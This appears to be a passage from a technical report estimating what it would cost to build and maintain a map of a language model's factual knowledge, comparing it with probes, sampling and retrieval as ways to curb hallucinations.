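*Co-LMLM*'s errors give a rough idea of how much such a rule could achieve. Suppose the rule made the model abstain on all 12 questions it got wrong without doing a lookup, and on none that it got right. The system would then answer 88 of the 100 questions, and 33 of those answers, or 37.5%, would still be wrong. Most of those errors came from lookups that returned the wrong thing, and an explicit "not found" cannot prevent such errors. The model is very small, though, and a larger one would probably write better queries.

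Keeping facts in a separate store has so far caused little measured loss of language ability. On five tests of everyday reasoning and language understanding, *Co-LMLM* averaged 55.1% and the ordinary model 55.0%, while random guessing would score 30.7%. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, *Co-LMLM* scored 40.6% and the ordinary model 41.8%. These are easy tests of small models, so they provide little evidence about the long chains of reasoning that people now expect from the best systems.

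A strict rule would do more harm than those scores suggest, because the models in these tests could guess when a lookup failed. The rule would block reasonable inferences along with guesses, as would a knowledge map that blocks every unsourced statement. The model could leave out a missing birthday and still write fluently, but a biography of an obscure person might lack most of its facts. A developer could allow inferences if the model labelled them as guesses, but that would bring back the problem of deciding when the model is sure enough to omit the label.

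## What a continuously updated map of a model's knowledge would cost

Nobody has built a complete knowledge map, so any estimate of its cost depends on assumptions. The rough calculation below is for a large model and uses published figures where they exist and round numbers elsewhere.

### Testing a billion facts

Let N be the number of weights a model uses for each token, called its active parameters, and D the number of tokens in its training text. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because each of these weights is used in one multiplication and one addition. During training, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about another 4N operations per token, so training on all D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

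Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Asking it about one billion facts, ten times each at 100 tokens per attempt, would use a trillion tokens and 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2.2% of the training compute. Repeating the tests at 100 checkpoints would take 2.2 times as much compute as training the model.

The size of the model makes no difference to this ratio, because N cancels out:

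testing cost / training cost = test tokens / 3D

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a real model, V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the assumed figure. One round of tests would take only 1% of that, because the model trained on more text. About 100 rounds would take as much computation as the training.

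The assumed number of facts may be too low. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) lists 8.1 billion statements in Wikidata, the free database linked to Wikipedia. Testing all of them once would take 18% of the compute of the assumed training run. Models that reason before answering also use far more than 100 tokens per attempt. At 2,000 tokens, one round on a billion facts would take 44%.

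A developer could cut these costs in three ways. After one full round, the developer could retest only facts on topics that appeared in the latest training text, but this would miss any losses on other topics. Checking the probability the model gives to a known answer takes one pass of about 30 tokens instead of ten attempts, but it tests only one wording of the question. The developer could also test a random sample of 10 million facts, with 1,000 from each of 10,000 topics. This would measure accuracy on each topic to within about three percentage points, but the sample would probably leave out any particular fact, such as Edith Marlow's birthday.

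| Tests at 100 checkpoints | Share of training compute |
|---|---|
| All facts, ten attempts each | 222% |
| All facts once, then 5% of them at each later checkpoint | 13% |
| All facts, probability of the known answer only | 7% |
| A sample of 10 million facts, ten attempts each | 2.2% |

If the model kept learning after release, retesting every fact daily would take as much compute each year as eight training runs. Retesting 5% of the facts each day would take about 41% of the compute of one training run per year.

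*Olmo 3* (2025) prices an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, at $2. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training would cost about $12.5 million and one round of tests about $280,000. Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating answers than when it is being trained, so the tests could cost several times more.

Outside customers would pay list prices for a trillion output tokens. That would be $280,000 for DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model at the price in *AgBench* (2026), about $4 million for V4 Pro at the peak price in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), and $30 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the price in *PremiseCheck* (2026).

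The map also requires a record of which facts the training text contains, so a program has to read all of that text. A model with 1 billion parameters could do this using 0.3% of the training compute, but a model as large as the trained one would need a third of the training compute.

### Asking a model to list what it knows

The closest thing to a published price comes from GPTKB, a project that prompts a model to list facts about one subject, then repeats the request for every named person, place or thing in the reply. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) started with the engineer Vannevar Bush and extracted 101 million facts from GPT-4o-mini in 27 hours, for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted 100 million from GPT-4.1 in 18 days, for $14,136. At the GPT-4.1 rate, a billion facts would cost about $141,000.

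The method is cheap partly because the model lists many facts in one reply and states each only once, so the method doesn't measure how reliably the model can repeat them. It also collects false statements. In a sample of 1,000 statements from GPT-4.1, an automated web check rated 75.5% true and 19.5% false.

These early runs mostly identified subjects by name alone, which merged people who shared a name and split anyone who had two. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) sorts out the names as it goes and contains 38.4 million facts. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) put that run's cost at $7,000 in *GPTKB Studio*, or about $180,000 per billion facts. In their tests, sorting out names raised the number of requests per fact about eightfold. Only 78% of the merges they checked were correct, and a wrong merge could give Edith Marlow another botanist's birthday.

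A list made this way is also incomplete. Google's Gemma 4 produced about 51,000 facts on San Francisco when asked in English and 64,000 when asked in Spanish. A developer who assumed the model lacked every fact missing from the list would make it abstain from questions it could answer.

### Storing the evidence

The map would be small enough to store on a laptop. The 100 million facts in GPTKB v1.5 are available as a 4-gigabyte download, so a billion facts would take about 40 gigabytes. Adding a one-byte test result for each fact at 100 checkpoints would bring the total to about 140 gigabytes.

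The training text needs much more space. *Infini-gram* uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its place in the sorted list, so an index of 15 trillion tokens would take 105 terabytes. Liu and colleagues keep OLMoTrace's index of 4.6 trillion tokens on 40 terabytes of disk, which is consistent with this estimate.

A newer index, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller. It compresses the text and the index together into 44% of the text's original size. At about 4 bytes of text per token, 15 trillion tokens would need about 26 terabytes. Indexing 46 terabytes of text took 50 days on one server, and would take 19 hours on 75. Searches are slower than in the original system. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, compared with under 0.02 seconds, and a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

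Searching by meaning instead of exact wording requires vectors. Storing a 1,024-number vector for each token, at 2 bytes per number, would take about 31 petabytes, almost 300 times as much as the standard text index. Storing one vector per 100-token passage would take about 307 terabytes and be enough for most searches.

Attribution, which estimates how much each document influenced an answer, needs petabytes of storage. The TrackStar index that Chang and colleagues built takes 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 petabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) estimates that its own method could handle more than 100 billion tokens with 1 petabyte.

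*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses these records heavily. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, its smaller index takes 334 gibibytes (about 358 gigabytes). Each example has at most 512 tokens, so 15 trillion tokens would need at least 7,700 times as much space, or about 2.8 petabytes.

| Record for 15 trillion training tokens | Estimated size |
|---|---|
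| One billion facts with 100 test results each | 0.14 terabytes |
| Compressed text index | 26 terabytes |
| Standard text index | 105 terabytes |
| One vector per 100-token passage | 307 terabytes |
| Compressed attribution index | 2,800 terabytes |
| TrackStar's attribution index | 8,200 terabytes |
| One vector per token | 31,000 terabytes |

Attribution also takes a lot of computing power. According to *Traceprop* (2026), existing methods make one or two extra passes over the training data after training ends, and each pass takes about as much computation as training on that text once. Traceprop avoids the extra passes by saving the necessary quantities during training, but those records still have to be stored.

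Li and colleagues needed 186 hours on two H200 chips to prepare their smaller index, then 222 seconds to process 1,000 questions. An index 7,700 times the size would take about 2.9 million chip-hours to prepare, and the same machine would then need 20 days to process 1,000 questions. Many machines could share the work. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data, however, and leave full pretraining to future research. Attribution on this scale might help a developer investigate a particular failure, but it is far too slow for checking ordinary replies.

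### The delay added to each answer

Looking up a fact in the finished map would take almost no time, but comparing a whole reply with the training text takes longer. OLMoTrace needs about 960 disk reads per token because it searches 12 parts of its index. An index of 15 trillion tokens would have at least 30 parts, and a 458-token reply would take about 14 seconds on the same disks, compared with the 4.5 seconds Liu and colleagues measured. Adding disks would shorten the wait.

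Methods that need less computation than a continuously updated map vary widely in how much they use. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) measured a probe that added 0.013 seconds, or about 2%, to a writing time of 0.64 seconds. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate model to examine the answer, and its detectors take 0.05 to 0.2 seconds. Repeated sampling takes much more computation, which *HalluSAE* (2026) puts at five to ten times that of a single answer. Running the samples at the same time reduces the delay but not the total computation.

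A single search is also quick. In *ShiftRAG* (2026), encoding the question and searching the store took 0.15 seconds, while writing the answer took 2.64 seconds. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found median response times of 3.6 seconds with keyword search, 4.0 seconds with search by meaning, and 2.8 seconds when the prompt contained the full documents. The differences in average time were not statistically significant.

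The delay grows when a model plans its own searches. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), models that reasoned while looking up financial data took 25 to 45 seconds per question. Typical token use ranged from about 9,000 for Google's models to 75,000 for Claude, although companies count reasoning tokens differently.

Checking claims against long documents takes a similar amount of time. The specialised checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026) took 34 to 38 seconds per item, and leading commercial models took about 50. Shorter claims would be faster to check. The price depends heavily on the checker. If an answer contains 50 claims, and each check uses 600 input tokens and 20 output tokens, GPT-5.5 would cost 18 cents per answer at the list prices above, and V4 Flash would cost less than half a cent.

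### Costs that are not computation

When two sources disagree, someone has to decide which is right. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) cites an estimate that Cyc, a collection of facts and rules that experts wrote by hand, cost $120 million, or $2 to $6 per statement. If 1% of a billion facts had conflicting sources, settling them at that price would cost $20 million to $60 million, more than the assumed cost of the training run. Choosing between two birthdays is probably easier than writing a rule for Cyc. A model could settle many of the conflicts, but its mistakes would enter the map as facts.

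Facts also change. If 2% of the billion facts changed each year, the map would need about 55,000 corrections a day. Correcting an entry doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would have to abstain or use the stored value until its next round of training.

Wikidata gives an idea of the work involved. As of May 2025, it had 117 million items and 2.35 billion edits, about 20 edits per item, according to the directory civictech.guide. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, describes a crisis at Wikidata going back to 2015. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, the records that would help most against invented citations, and Wikidata has now split them from its main graph.

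The developer also needs legal access to the text. Liu and colleagues note that training data are often proprietary, and that OLMoTrace can expose copyrighted passages and personal information. A company could keep the passages secret and release only a count of matching documents. But users then couldn't check the evidence, and the count could still reveal that a private person appears in the data.

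An incomplete map makes a model withhold correct answers. If a model can answer 60% of questions correctly but the map covers only four-fifths of those answers, a rule that limits the model to what the map covers cuts correct answers to 48% of questions. Real gaps may be larger. Only 43% of the subjects that GPT-4.1 listed for GPTKB v1.5 appear in Wikidata, although a web search could verify that 85% exist. At least 42% of the subjects are therefore real but missing from Wikidata, and a developer who used Wikidata as the answer key would block every statement about them. The loss on ordinary questions would be smaller, because people ask about well-known subjects more often.

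### Which expense could pay for itself

A check is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm it prevents. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that checks its own confidence and searches online when that confidence is low. Only 3% of its answers contradicted the reference, compared with 20% for an ordinary GPT model. Each answer cost 1.7 cents and took 55 seconds on average, so preventing one contradiction cost about 10 cents. That is a trivial amount for a lawyer who could be fined $5,000 for citing an invented case, but few people would wait a minute for the answer to a trivia question.

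A probe takes so little computation that a developer could run one on every reply, though its errors limit its usefulness. Drawing a few extra samples suits customers who cannot access the model's weights and only occasionally ask important questions. Search works best for obscure or changing facts because it can supply the answer as well as expose a gap in the model's knowledge.

A full map uses less computing power than sampling only if the model gets enough questions. One round of tests, with ten attempts at each of a billion facts, uses as much computing power as drawing ten samples for each of a billion questions. If the map replaced sampling, a service that gets a billion factual questions a day would save that much computing power in a day, while a hospital that gets 10,000 a day would need 274 years.

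The stronger objection to a full map is that its tests need an answer key. If a developer has a reliable key for a billion facts, the model could look up the answers there, which would add a fraction of a second per question. The tests would then show only when the model could safely skip the lookup, which would save very little time.

The tests are more useful to people who want to know what is in the weights. A developer could use a sample of 10 million facts to find out which topics a model knows less well after a new round of training. A regulator or a large customer could test a model on a million facts about medicines before approving it. Ten attempts per fact would cost about $30,000 at GPT-5.5's list price, assuming a checked reference already exists.

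Continuous updating makes the most sense for a model that keeps learning and often has to answer without access to a store, for example on a device with no connection. Testing 5% of the facts each day would cost about $5 million a year at the assumed training price. A large company could afford that, but a device with room for the 140-gigabyte map would also have room for the facts themselves.
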